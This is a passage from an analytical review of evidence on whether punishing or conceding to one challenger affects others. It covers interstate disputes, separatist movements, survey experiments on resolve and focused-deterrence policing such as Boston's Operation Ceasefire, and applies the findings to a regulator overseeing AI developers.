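Press observed that, oddly, the leaders who ignored their enemies' past actions assumed that those enemies were studying theirs, in a passage from his book quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*. These leaders therefore went to great lengths to protect their reputations. A 1965 US Defense Department memo attributed 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation, according to War on the Rocks. Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that fear for the Soviet Union's reputation was one of the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan.

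Shiping Tang, another sceptic, called leaders' concern for reputation an irrational "cult". The American Conservative suggests that leaders see their opponents as inherently more aggressive and less rational than themselves. A leader who believed this would fear that any retreat might provoke an attack, and would not be much reassured by a rival's retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo thought it more likely that leaders were right to care about reputation and that the sceptics had looked for evidence of it in the wrong places.

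American presidents have varied widely in how much they cared about a reputation for resolve. Jimmy Carter resisted his national security adviser's repeated calls to fight for it, Bill Clinton often invoked it in crises, and Barack Obama thought that proving a willingness to bomb was about the worst reason to use force. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves trace these differences to the presidents' psychology and beliefs, so a president's concern for reputation is weak evidence that rivals are paying attention.

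Press had studied Berlin from the Western side, but the rivals' own records would be better evidence. Danielle Lupton later examined Khrushchev's dealings with Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* reports her conclusion that individual leaders can gain or lose a reputation for resolve through what they say and do. If she is right, American leaders had reason to worry about how they looked to Khrushchev, even though they paid little attention to his broken threats.

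## Statistical studies of interstate disputes and separatist movements

Researchers who count disputes can check whether governments that backed down attracted more challengers afterwards than governments that did not. This comparison can include the years without disputes, which records of crises leave out.

### States that backed down

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made this comparison using 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. They recorded which country started each dispute, because a government that has backed down may start one to repair its image. Without that information, such a dispute would look like a challenge from another country prompted by the retreat.

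They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and as having shown resolve if it fought and won. Other outcomes counted as neither, because watchers could read them either way. Egypt lost the 1973 war militarily, for example, but showed how much it would risk against a stronger opponent. Backing down scores 1 in the following year, and the score falls by a tenth of a point each year after that, so it stops counting after a decade.

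The table compares countries that backed down in the previous year with countries that had not done so for ten years.

| Earlier retreat | New challenge | Chance of the new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Over any issue | From any country | more than 2.5 times as high |
| Over any issue, adjusting for how many disputes the country had been in | From any country | more than twice as high |
| Over any issue, with the same adjustment | From countries it had not yielded to | about 60% higher |
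| Over territory | Over territory | more than 15 times as high |
| Over something else | Over territory | slightly higher, but not statistically significant |

The 60 per cent figure matters most for anyone trying to deter many challengers, because it excludes the country that won the concession. Other countries seem to have learned something from the concession, though less than the winner did.

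Standing firm also seemed to deter challenges. Other states were 50 per cent more likely to challenge a country with no military victory in the past ten years than one that had won in the previous year. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found this difference only after adjusting for how many disputes each country had been in. They also adjusted for power, democracy, distance and alliances. The effect of backing down remained when they used a different dataset of crises and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times.

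### Retreat as a symptom of weakness

A country may back down because it is weak and attract challengers for the same reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all countries are weak, and that each year challengers target 20 per cent of the weak ones and 5 per cent of the strong ones, whatever they did before. Suppose also that every country has had one dispute, in which 80 per cent of the weak and 20 per cent of the strong backed down. Challengers will then target 17 per cent of the countries that backed down and 8 per cent of those that stood firm. Backing down would seem to double the risk of being challenged, even though no challenger had learned anything from it.

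The adjustment for power removes only part of this problem, because it accounts for how unequal two countries are but not for which one is weaker. Comparing a pair with itself at other times accounts for lasting differences, but a country's sudden decline could still cause both its retreat and new challenges to it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the risk of new challenges remained just as high after the leader who backed down had left office. Either reputation or weakness could explain this, since a new leader inherits both the country's record and its weakness.

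General weakness explains the results on territory less well, because a weak country should attract territorial claims whatever issue it last yielded on. But countries with unsettled borders have more occasions to yield territory and more neighbours who want it, so the fifteenfold figure probably overstates the effect of reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a similar pattern in disputes over who should govern a country, but not in disputes over policy, perhaps because policy disputes are so varied. Of the three types, policy disputes are the most similar to a dispute between a regulator and a firm.

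Even if reputation accounts for the entire 60 per cent figure, whether a threat is worth carrying out also depends on how likely other challengers are to act after a punishment. In the earlier licensing example, withdrawing the licence was worthwhile only if it cut the other eleven firms' chance of violating by more than 18 percentage points. If letting the first firm off raises that chance by 60 per cent, withdrawal is worthwhile only if each firm's chance of violating after a punishment is more than 30 per cent. If that chance were 5 per cent, leniency would raise it to only 8 per cent, and the penalty would cost more than it saved.

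In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo themselves doubted that a better reputation would today justify losses on the scale of the Korean War. They thought reputation most valuable to a country with commitments in many regions. The United States can concentrate its forces in many places but not all at once, so each challenge its record prevents makes it less likely to face more than it can handle. A deterrer with limited enforcement capacity therefore has an extra reason to value its reputation, provided it can earn one without using up that capacity.

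### The same opponent and the same region

Earlier statistical work by Paul Huth and his co-authors found that countries that were conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent. Bullying also led to trouble later, which counts against the theory that toughness always improves a reputation. *Revisiting Reputation* recounts James Fearon's objection that these studies treated countries with no earlier crisis like countries that had handled one well. Countries with no earlier crisis may have had less to fight about.

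According to Sartori's unpublished 2016 draft, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, Huth concluded in 1997 that past behaviour is most likely to matter in disputes with the same adversary or in the same region. Sartori cites Marc Crescenzi's 2007 work on reputations for violence as further evidence that states learn mainly from disputes that resemble their own. Disputes can be similar in their balance of power or interests as well as their location.

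Sartori gives a reason why reputations form less easily when challengers keep changing. In her model a defender faces two disputes, and its resolve in the second may differ from its resolve in the first. A challenger who expects to return has a reason to accept losses in testing the defender, because it can use what it learns. If someone else comes next, the first challenger takes the losses but can't use what it learned. Twelve developers that each expect one clash with a regulator therefore have less reason to test it than one developer that expects twelve clashes.

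Her model also implies that reputations form most easily when resolve changes somewhat between disputes. Challengers can tell resolute defenders from irresolute ones only if an irresolute defender accepts a poor deal and so reveals its weakness. If that weakness will last, revealing it would hurt the defender so much in the next dispute that no deal the challenger is willing to offer would make up for it.

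### The price of a false threat

In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), Sartori studied reputations for honesty instead of resolve. If a state is caught bluffing, others may not believe it later when it threatens to fight over something it cares about. A state that gives way on a minor issue without threatening anyone may look uninterested, but it has not lied. States therefore have a reason to save their threats for what matters to them, which gives others a reason to believe those threats.

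Suppose a regulator would not enforce a minor rule but could pretend that it would. The bluff has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 5 units of harm, so it prevents an expected 3 units. If a firm calls the bluff, the regulator's threat against a later offence that would do 20 units of harm becomes 30 percentage points less likely to work. The expected added harm is 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 units, so the bluff is worthwhile. If there are two such later offences, the expected added harm is 4.8 units, and the bluff is no longer worthwhile.

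More challengers therefore give this regulator a reason not to bluff, since it would certainly back down, unlike the weak chain store, which could fight to keep its bluff believable. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo grouped states that yielded after making threats with states that yielded without making any, so their results cannot show whether yielding does more harm after a threat.

### Governments with many potential separatists

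A government with several ethnic minorities is in much the same position as a regulator with many firms. If it grants one group autonomy, the others may ask for it too. Walter argued in *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) that governments refuse to negotiate with early challengers for this reason. In her account, Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede.

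*Building Reputation* (Walter, 2006) tested the argument on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were less likely to make concessions when their countries had more ethnic groups, and when the land that might later be disputed was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third.

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, reproduced the first of these results from her data, which covered 86 movements in 51 countries. They estimate that if a country had ten more ethnic groups, its government's chance of conceding something would fall from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent.

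Sambanis and colleagues then checked Walter's record of who had received concessions and found many omissions. She had recorded none for the Nagas and Tripuris, though India gave each group its own state, or for the Eritreans, who won independence. Of the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession for 59 per cent. Sambanis and colleagues put the figure at 4 per cent, or 16 per cent under a stricter definition. They also assembled a much longer list of 464 movements, about a third of them violent, compared with more than half in the list Walter had used.

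The table converts their estimates into the chance that a government would concede something if its country had ten more ethnic groups. Each calculation starts from a 50% chance.

| Data | Effect of one more ethnic group on the underlying score | Chance of a concession with ten more groups |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's data | −0.10 | 16% |
| Walter's data with corrected concessions | −0.04 | 34% |
| The same, with the stricter definition | −0.01 | 46% |
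| New random sample of movements | +0.02 | 58% |
| The same, with the stricter definition | +0.08 | 79% |

Only Walter's original estimate and the last one are statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. India accounted for almost a tenth of Walter's cases, and without it the effect she found halved and was no longer significant.

The broader definition is generous enough to include a 1977 agreement on a federal Cyprus that nobody implemented and a 1996 accord with Mexico's Mayans that the government later weakened. But the stricter definition supports Walter no better, so objections to these cases have little force. Sambanis and colleagues did not reject the reputation argument outright. They suggested that a government might refuse concessions to protect its reputation only if it was also strong enough to fight the next challenger, as Treisman's models imply.

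These results cast doubt on the claim that governments act tougher when more challengers are watching. So does the Princeton experiment, in which players facing eight entrants fought no more than players facing four. The statistical results concern the deterrer's behaviour, so they don't show whether the watchers learn from a concession.

### Does one concession lead to another rebellion?

Walter (2006), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, used data on ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000 to study those watching how a government treats other challengers. Groups were more likely to seek self-determination if the government had already given in to another group or if it expected few further challengers. The second case resembles the end of the chain-store game, when the incumbent has few markets left to protect.

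Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, did not find this pattern in data from 1989 to 2004. Ethnic groups were no more inclined to fight after nearby groups had succeeded with separatist demands.

Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, proposed that a concession's effect on other groups depends on how the first group won it and who was watching. They studied 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. Right after a government gave one group autonomy, the odds that another group would start a territorial civil war were almost four times as high, after adjusting for other causes. They counted conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths in a year and assumed the effect of a concession halved every three years.

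Concessions that followed fighting made other groups more likely to start a war, but autonomy granted without an armed conflict had no detectable effect. The increase was among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in the central government. Their yearly chance of starting a war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year after another group had won autonomy by fighting, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten years. When a government gave former rebels a share of central power, the chance rose by almost 2 points among groups still excluded from that power.

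India illustrates how a group might learn that violence works. In the 1950s Prime Minister Nehru made concessions only to language movements that rejected violence. More such demands followed, but organized armed conflict did not. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the north-east. In 1989 a Bodo rebel leader there pointed to the accords other armed groups had signed and said that New Delhi "has approved the methods employed for their objectives".

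That leader learned which tactic the government rewarded, which is more specific than learning that it was weak. If firms reason the same way, a regulator can do less damage by exempting a developer that asks than by letting off one that has already broken the rule.

The evidence for this distinction is suggestive. The difference between autonomy granted before and after fighting passes only the more lenient of the usual statistical tests. Groups that see others win peaceful concessions may also make more peaceful demands, which a count of civil wars does not include.

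Bormann and Savun can explain much of the disagreement between Walter and Forsberg. In their data, autonomy for one group set off rebellions by others mostly before 1990, so Forsberg's study began after most of the effect had passed. Walter's data overrepresented aggrieved groups, which are the ones that respond, while Forsberg averaged over all groups, including those with little reason to rebel. But Bormann and Savun proposed their conditions to account for results already known, and tested them on much of the same history.

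They also found that governments that defeated a rebel group and then gave it autonomy saw a strong increase in rebellions by other groups. Those groups may have paid more attention to what the losers received than to the government's resolve, since a military victory should have discouraged them if they cared only about resolve. A regulator that wins a long court case and then waives the fine could have the same problem.

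Another of their estimates supports the idea that a larger audience helps the deterrer. Doubling the number of ethnic groups in a country cut the odds that any one of them would start a territorial war by about four fifths. Bormann and Savun considered this consistent with Walter's prediction that groups expect a government with many potential challengers to resist. But very diverse countries may also contain many groups that do not want self-rule, which would lower the average risk without deterring anyone.

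### Concessions that governments chose not to make

Governments choose when to concede, so the concessions they make can make conceding look safer than it is. Suppose 100 governments each face one separatist group. Fifty know that a concession would set off two further rebellions, so they refuse. The other 50 have no other discontented minorities, so they concede and face no further rebellions. A researcher who looked only at actual concessions would call them harmless, even though concessions by the first 50 governments would have set off 100 further rebellions.

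Strategic selection of this kind makes backing down look less harmful than it is, while hidden weakness makes it look more harmful. Researchers can adjust for army size or national income, but they cannot observe a government's private resolve or its own estimate of what would follow a concession, and adding more cases does not solve this problem. The same problem affects research on when governments negotiate with terror groups, which Kalin, Pearson and Olson Lounsbery (2026) study in *Reputation and Restraint*.

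Researchers also disagree about who backed down. Walter recorded no Russian concession to Chechnya. Sambanis and colleagues pointed out that Russia offered it far-reaching autonomy in 1992, and a power-sharing arrangement in 1997 after the first Chechen war, which the Chechens rejected. Russia had both fought to keep Chechnya and offered it much of what other republics might want. Researchers have to code this as a single score, but the effect on Russia's reputation depended on whether the other republics noticed the fighting or the offers.

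## Survey experiments on how observers judge resolve

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not fully separate the effect of a retreat from the effect of whatever weakness caused it, because governments do not back down at random. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read different versions of a crisis, which vary details such as how a country behaved in earlier disputes. Respondents then estimate how likely the country is to stand firm this time. If the average answers differ between versions by more than sampling error, the details that varied must be the cause.

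### Does a reputation belong to the leader or to the country?

In 1982 Jervis asked whether a president who acts boldly earns a reputation only for himself or also for his successors, and complained that nobody had solid evidence either way. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth took up his question in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), expecting observers to attach a reputation to whoever makes the decisions. If one leader controls foreign policy, that leader's record is the best guide to what the country will do, but if a parliament or party constrains the leader, the country's record should still be a useful guide after the leader is gone.

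In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B, in which four details varied:

- whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B
- whether A's present leader or an earlier one was in charge at the time
- whether A's leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy
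- whether A was militarily stronger than B, weaker, or about equal

Respondents then picked one of five ranges for the chance that A would back down, from 0–20 per cent up to 80–100 per cent. They earned 60 cents, plus up to 40 cents for remembering the four details, and 82 per cent remembered them all.

If A had backed down before, respondents on average put the chance that it would stand firm now at 35 per cent. If it had stood firm before, they put the chance at 80 per cent. A's record made about as much difference when A was strong as when it was weak. This is hard to reconcile with Press's current calculus theory, unless respondents used the record to work out how much A cared about the territory.

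A scenario with so few details gives people little besides the record to judge by. Renshon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in February 2015, based on a war game at the Brookings Institution. In the scenario, Iran had left nuclear talks and blamed the United States for a bombing at an Iranian nuclear site, Iranian-backed terrorists had killed American tourists and scientists, and the US Navy was blockading the Strait of Hormuz. The table shows the effect of a firm record on the estimated chance of standing firm, in percentage points, for both experiments.

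| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a firm record, averaged over all versions | 45 | 34 |
| Extra effect if the present leader made the record and has little influence | 16 | 5 |
| Extra effect if the present leader made the record and has great influence | 24 | 11 |

Most of a country's reputation remained when its leader changed. When A's leader had complete control, a firm record added 51 points if that leader had made it and 28 points if a predecessor had, so a change of leader removed a little under half of the effect. The leader's share was smaller in the Iranian case. Renshon and colleagues put the effect under a new Iranian leader at 38 points, which does not fit well with an average of 34, but most of the reputation remained on either figure. The evidence that a leader's influence matters is weaker. In the first experiment, influence increased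 the leader's share by 8 points, with a margin of error of 6.

A new leader therefore inherits only part of the country's reputation, which can help or hurt. A government whose predecessor let offenders go unpunished inherits much of that bad record but not all of it, and one whose predecessor was strict may have to prove itself again. How much of the record carries over should depend on who decides on punishment. In the earlier licensing example, if a minister personally chooses whether to withdraw a licence, the eleven other developers may see an election as a reason to test the next minister. The record should carry over if career officials decide under a published rule. It should also carry over better between leaders of the same party, because Renshon and colleagues expect observers to rely on the country's record when successive leaders think alike.

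Other evidence is consistent with the survey's results. Three earlier studies found that a change of leader mattered more in authoritarian countries, where leaders have more personal control. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no drop in challenges after a change of leader, and one possible reason is that a reputation stays with the country.

In the abstract scenario, all of A's earlier disputes were with B, so the experiment measures what observers expect when two old rivals meet again. It cannot show whether a third country would expect A to treat it the way A treated B, which is what a deterrer with many challengers needs to know.

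### Toughness in another field

In August 1981 President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and an aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials in Moscow were impressed. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, asked when a leader's conduct at home changes how foreigners expect that leader to act abroad.

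They argued that what observers learn from a leader's handling of a domestic matter depends on how similar its costs are to those of a foreign conflict, and on its salience, which is how much the leader cares about it compared with foreign policy. A leader who accepts deaths while putting down a protest reveals something about how many deaths he would accept in a war, but an unpopular speech does not reveal this. Salience matters because observers learn little when a leader may be acting to impress them. In a long chain-store game, they learn nothing from an early fight, because even a weak incumbent would fight. A leader who might lose power to protesters is not thinking about the next foreign crisis, so his response is better evidence of his resolve.

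In their formal model, an observer compares how likely a leader is to fight abroad if he stood firm at home and if he backed down. The gap widens as either similarity or salience rises. If either falls below a minimum, the observer learns nothing from the domestic choice. When there is enough of both, the observer can learn at least as much from that choice as from a past international crisis.

They tested this in June 2021 on 1,878 respondents recruited online. Each rated five leaders of Arcadia, a fictional autocracy in dispute with the United States over a sea route. The leaders' past choices varied independently, so most profiles mixed signs of toughness and weakness.

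| The leader's earlier choice | Increase in the chance that respondents thought the leader likely to use force (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Had police violently repress protesters | 24 |
| Took power by violently overthrowing the previous leader | 11 |
| Refused to compromise on a major domestic policy | 7 |
| Went ahead with a controversial speech | about 2 |

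Each figure compares a leader who stood firm with one who backed down on the same matter. The figures for repression and for fighting abroad are too close to tell apart statistically. The effect of the speech disappeared when Goldfien and colleagues used the full six-point scale instead of dividing answers into likely and unlikely.

A smaller experiment in January 2022, with 486 respondents, replaced Arcadia with China. The earlier crisis was a border dispute with India, and the new one was a confrontation with the United States in the South China Sea. Standing firm against India had the largest effect of any choice tested, so these respondents drew conclusions from how a state had treated a different opponent. This result supports Schelling more directly than the experiment with Countries A and B. Repressing protesters had about two thirds of the effect of standing firm against India.

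The large effect of violence at home may be partly due to what it suggests about a leader's morals. In the Chinese version, the leader also had to respond to a terrorist attack. Respondents expected more resolve abroad if he had ordered a lawful police campaign than if he had given in, and still more if he had ordered police to burn down a village. Goldfien and colleagues see burning a village as closer to war, but they accept that the leader's lack of scruples also raised the estimates. A regulator shows resolve by paying for lawsuits and putting up with angry ministers, so the 7-point effect of refusing to compromise on domestic policy is probably a better guide to what it could gain than the 24-point effect of repression.

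On this theory, AI developers could learn something from how a government treats banks or drug companies. A government that spent five years in court against a large bank has shown that it will put up with long, expensive litigation, while one that has fined thousands of lorry drivers has shown only that it will punish people who can't fight back. The bank case would be especially informative if the government had strong reasons of its own to win, because developers could not dismiss it as a show put on for other industries. For the same reasons, giving way to the bank could damage the government's reputation with developers.

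Foreign observers also have many more chances to judge a leader by domestic conduct than by conduct in international crises. Goldfien and colleagues cite data showing that the average country faced one international crisis every 11 years after the Second World War, while the average leader has to respond to a protest every 1.4 years.

### What else observers look at

Observers judge a country's resolve by more than its past actions. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, varied many features of a crisis at once to see which ones people used. Ordinary Americans relied heavily on a country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions. Kertzer and colleagues called them "intuitive deterrence theorists" because deterrence theorists recommend much the same list. Respondents also expected democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, contrary to a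 well-known argument that democratic leaders are more credible because voters punish them for backing down.

The signals either tied a leader's hands, for example through a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon, or sank costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops. Schelling's pledge of reputation is a way of tying hands. Danielle Lupton concluded from her work on Khrushchev that leaders earn reputations through words as well as deeds, and she also ran survey experiments for her book *Reputation for Resolve* (2020). If she is right, a new regulator starts to build a reputation with its first public statements, before it has punished anyone.

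Observers' feelings about a country may also affect how resolved they think it is, but a study of hypothetical countries cannot measure those feelings. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) used a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 places around China, from Kazakhstan to New Zealand. Respondents imagined a crisis between China and their own country. Those who thought China powerful expected it to be more resolved, as deterrence theory predicts. Those who disliked China also expected it to be more resolved, and dislike predicted respondents' answers about as well as beliefs about China's power did.

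However, those feelings were not randomly assigned, and people may instead dislike China because they expect it to attack. If the feelings do shape the estimates, firms on good terms with a regulator might be more likely than others to expect it to back down.

### When, for whom and for what

Findings like these have changed the question scholars ask. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review by Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, treats the importance of reputation as increasingly settled and asks which observers are most likely to draw conclusions from it, and when. Huth had already suggested that past behavior matters most with the same adversary or in the same region. The three reviewers thought the newer books described such situations well but included too little about the people doing the judging, who may disagree about a rival even when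 they have the same file.

They also complained that scholars wrote almost entirely about resolve, as though a state had a single reputation. They wanted to know what a state had a reputation for doing. Chubb and colleagues took up this point by asking separately about China's willingness to use force, to impose economic punishment and to hold out. In 2012, for example, China kept its navy away from Scarborough Shoal, a reef it disputes with the Philippines. But it put economic pressure on the Philippines, refused to leave, and controlled the shoal after three months. An observer could reasonably have concluded that China was reluctant to use force but unlikely to give up.

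### From survey answers to decisions

Almost all of these respondents were members of the public, and researchers disagree about how officials would differ. Renshon and colleagues expected officials to reason more carefully and so draw stronger conclusions about who really holds power. But they also said officials might draw weaker ones, because they may already know so much about a rival that its record adds little, or may see little in common between crises. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting From the Hip* that the belief in standing firm to avoid later challenges is usually a gut feeling, while careful thought, in Kertzer's summary, tends towards diplomacy. Their argument is about what people want their own side to do, but if the same gut feeling shapes how people judge others, quick answers to an online survey may exaggerate how much officials would read into a retreat.

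The few experiments on officials suggest that they respond much as the public does. Kertzer and colleagues found that a group of elite decision makers agreed with the American public about costly signals and about democracies being less resolved. This is weaker evidence about past behaviour, the cue that matters most here. In a related experiment with Israeli elites, which Chubb and colleagues describe, the effect of costly signals depended partly on respondents' views on using military force. Kertzer later compared 162 effects from 48 pairs of experiments run on both elites and the public, and Goldfien and colleagues report that 88 per cent were statistically indistinguishable between the two groups. But officials are hard to recruit in large numbers, and a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

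Officials also tend to judge threats as a group. Chubb and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wayne and others in which groups rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did. A company board might likewise rate a regulator's resolve higher than its members would on their own.

Survey researchers also tell respondents whether a country stood firm or backed down, while real observers have to interpret what happened and may disagree. Before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Chinese officials warned of dire consequences, and the editor of a state tabloid raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. She landed safely. After she left, China fired dozens of missiles into the surrounding sea and rehearsed a blockade. Some foreign observers concluded that China was ready to use force over Taiwan, while others concluded that it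 had not carried out its threat.

Renshon and colleagues accept that their scenarios may make the record stand out more than it would in real life, but they argue that scholars should care mainly about whether an effect exists and its direction. That is a fair defence of the research, but a government deciding whether a punishment is worthwhile also needs to know the size of the effect.

Deterrence also depends on what watchers do, and respondents only said what they expected. Suppose a company would gain 30 by breaking a rule and lose 100 if punished, and that its beliefs shift as much as those of the people who read about Countries A and B. It puts the chance of punishment at 35 per cent after a retreat and 80 per cent after a firm response. It complies in both cases, because even the lower expected loss of 35 is more than the gain. If the gain were 50, it would break the rule after a retreat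 but comply after a firm response. Whether the same change in belief affects behaviour therefore depends on how tempting the offence is, and nobody in these surveys had anything to gain by challenging Country A.

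## Field trials of concentrating punishment on a few offenders

Police forces are in much the same position as Kleiman's regulator. They know of more offenders than they can punish, and the offenders hear what happens to one another. Since the 1990s many American cities have tried *focused deterrence*, concentrating limited punishment on a few named offenders or offences, with advance warning. Researchers then measured how offenders behaved by counting shootings and arrests.

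### Boston's Operation Ceasefire

In the early 1990s Boston had about 44 homicides a year of people aged 24 or under. A working group of police, probation officers, prosecutors and Harvard researchers traced most of them to feuds among 61 gangs with about 1,300 members. The group thought it could run three or four serious crackdowns at a time. With the gain of 30 and penalty of 100 from the earlier example, a police force that punished gangs at random would have needed to be able to crack down on 19 at once to rule out mass violence.

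The group proceeded as follows.

1. It named one offence, violence, and above all shooting. Officers told gangs that they would go on policing drug dealing as before, but that only violence would bring the special response.
2. It made an example of one gang. In March 1996 members of the Vamp Hill Kings were shooting one another on Bowdoin Street. The group decided that this first time it should punish before it warned, to build credibility. Police cut the street's drug trade by close to 80 per cent, probation officers visited the gang's leaders at night, and federal prosecutors took over a gun case that would normally have stayed in the state courts.
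3. It explained the new rule. On 15 May about a dozen Kings came to a courthouse meeting, where officials told them why the crackdown had happened and what would bring it back. A poster showed a gang member serving more than 19 years without parole after police had caught him with a single bullet.
4. It punished a gang that ignored the warnings. Officers had repeatedly told the leader of the Intervale Posse to calm things down. On 29 August they arrested 15 key members on federal drug charges and eight more people on state charges.
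5. It told everyone else. Officials held meetings in a school and in youth detention centres, and handed out a flier about the Posse that read "They were warned; they didn't listen".

In *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) call this "retail deterrence", an explicit threat to a small audience that can see what happened to others. The working group had planned to move from gang to gang, much as Kleiman later recommended, but violence fell so quickly that it never had to. When another gang seemed likely to cause trouble, officers reminded it of Bowdoin Street, and by their account the trouble stopped every time. About a year later they rounded up a new gang, the Buckshot Crew, which had also ignored a warning. Members of other gangs had reported the Crew, complaining that it would ruin things for everybody.

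### How much of the fall did Ceasefire cause?

Youth homicides fell from an average of 3.5 a month before the first meeting to 1.3 a month afterwards, a drop of 63 per cent. The researchers who evaluated Ceasefire had also helped design it. The drop remained after they adjusted for employment, the number of young people in the city and drug arrests. The sharpest break in the monthly counts came in June 1996, just after the first meeting. Some decline was likely anyway, because Ceasefire followed an unusually deadly summer and autumn, but the evaluators compared the later months with the whole period since 1991.

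Boston had no untreated gangs to serve as a comparison because the programme aimed to reach all of them. The evaluators looked at other cities instead and found that five of 39 had also had a sudden fall in youth homicide between 1991 and 1997. In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) compared Boston with the 95 largest American cities. They found some sign of a sharper drop in Boston, but there were too few deaths to draw a firm conclusion. A National Research Council committee found the link between Ceasefire and the decline compelling but could not say how much of the decline Ceasefire had caused, according to *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*.

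Boston let the programme lapse, then revived it in the mid-2000s, which allowed a better test. Researchers matched the gangs that police targeted with similar gangs that were neither their rivals nor their allies. Shootings involving the targeted gangs fell by 31 per cent relative to the matched gangs, about half the original estimate.

They also studied untargeted gangs that were rivals or allies of targeted ones. Shootings involving these gangs fell by 24 per cent. This is some of the most direct evidence that punishing one offender changes what others do, but fear of the police may not explain the whole drop. A gang whose rivals have stopped shooting has fewer attacks to avenge. Something similar could happen among AI developers, since a firm whose competitors obey a costly rule is under less pressure to break it.

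### Fifty evaluations

Braga and the criminologist David Weisburd have led three reviews that combine results from many cities. The first was *The Effects of Focused Deterrence Strategies on Crime*, and the latest is *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026).

| Review | Evaluations | Randomized trials | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11 | 1 | medium-sized |
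| 2019 | 24 | none | 0.38 standard deviations |
| 2026 | 50 | 9 | 23% less crime overall, 16% less in the randomized trials |

An effect of 0.38 standard deviations is below the usual benchmark of 0.5 for a medium effect, but is large for research on crime. In the 2019 review, every evaluation of a gang programme found at least one significant reduction. Programmes aimed at street drug markets had the smallest effects, and four of the nine showed no notable benefit.

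The 2019 review also found smaller effects in studies with more rigorous designs. Brennan, McPherson and colleagues (2026) argued in *Another Chance Fund Focused Deterrence* that the studies in the review did not justify calling the method effective. Most of the studies had small samples, and cities tended to adopt the method when violence was extreme and likely to fall anyway. Braga helped design Ceasefire, so the most cited summaries of the evidence come from one of the method's inventors.

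The nine randomized trials address part of this criticism. But most of them assigned individuals to receive a warning or not, so they miss much of the effect on watchers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 warned offenders commit 75 crimes instead of 100, and that 100 unwarned offenders hear about the crackdown and commit 90 instead of 100. Comparing the two groups would show a fall of 17 per cent among those warned, when the real fall was 25 per cent, and would miss the 10 per cent fall among the watchers. The gap between 23 and 16 per cent may therefore reflect better designs, the focus on individuals, or both.

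Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, describe several of these trials. In the Chicago area, young people in detention who attended warning meetings later had 18 per cent fewer arrests than those who did not. In New York State, parolees who had to attend such meetings violated parole less often in the next six months than those who did not have to, but had about as many arrests. Only one trial, in the English West Midlands, randomized whole groups. Members of the organized crime groups that police targeted were 35 per cent less likely to be arrested than members of the groups they did not target. This trial may be the closest to the case of firms, because organized crime groups pursue profit and make decisions together.

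### Baltimore and five English cities

Kapustin and colleagues evaluated a programme that began in Baltimore's Western police district in January 2022. The district had 18 criminally active groups, whose members made up about 2 per cent of its residents. A detective, an outreach worker and a local resident visited people at risk of shooting someone or being shot, warned them that violence would bring police attention, and offered them help with jobs and housing. Police built cases against people they suspected of recent shootings.

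Over 18 months, the number of people shot or killed fell by about a third compared with similar parts of the city. Total arrests did not change, but arrests for serious violence rose by 81 per cent, so the police redirected punishment instead of adding to it. Kapustin and colleagues could not attribute most of the decline to any single cause. Fear of arrest, time in custody, the offers of help and the residents' moral appeal all seem to have contributed, so a government that copied only the threat should expect a smaller decline.

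They also found no change in shootings elsewhere in Baltimore, even in areas with ties to the targeted groups. Shooters had not simply moved, but there was also no sign that groups outside the district had been deterred. That differs from the Boston result, perhaps because nobody had yet threatened those groups. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and several of its authors help the city run the programme, three of them for pay.

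Baltimore had tried focused deterrence twice before, in programmes that began in 1998 and 2014. Both showed early promise, then collapsed amid political infighting and changes of management. Braga, MacDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Focused deterrence, strategic management, and effective gun violence prevention*, call the method notoriously difficult to implement and sustain. Offenders who outlasted both programmes have reason to doubt the third, a reputation problem that the authorities created themselves.

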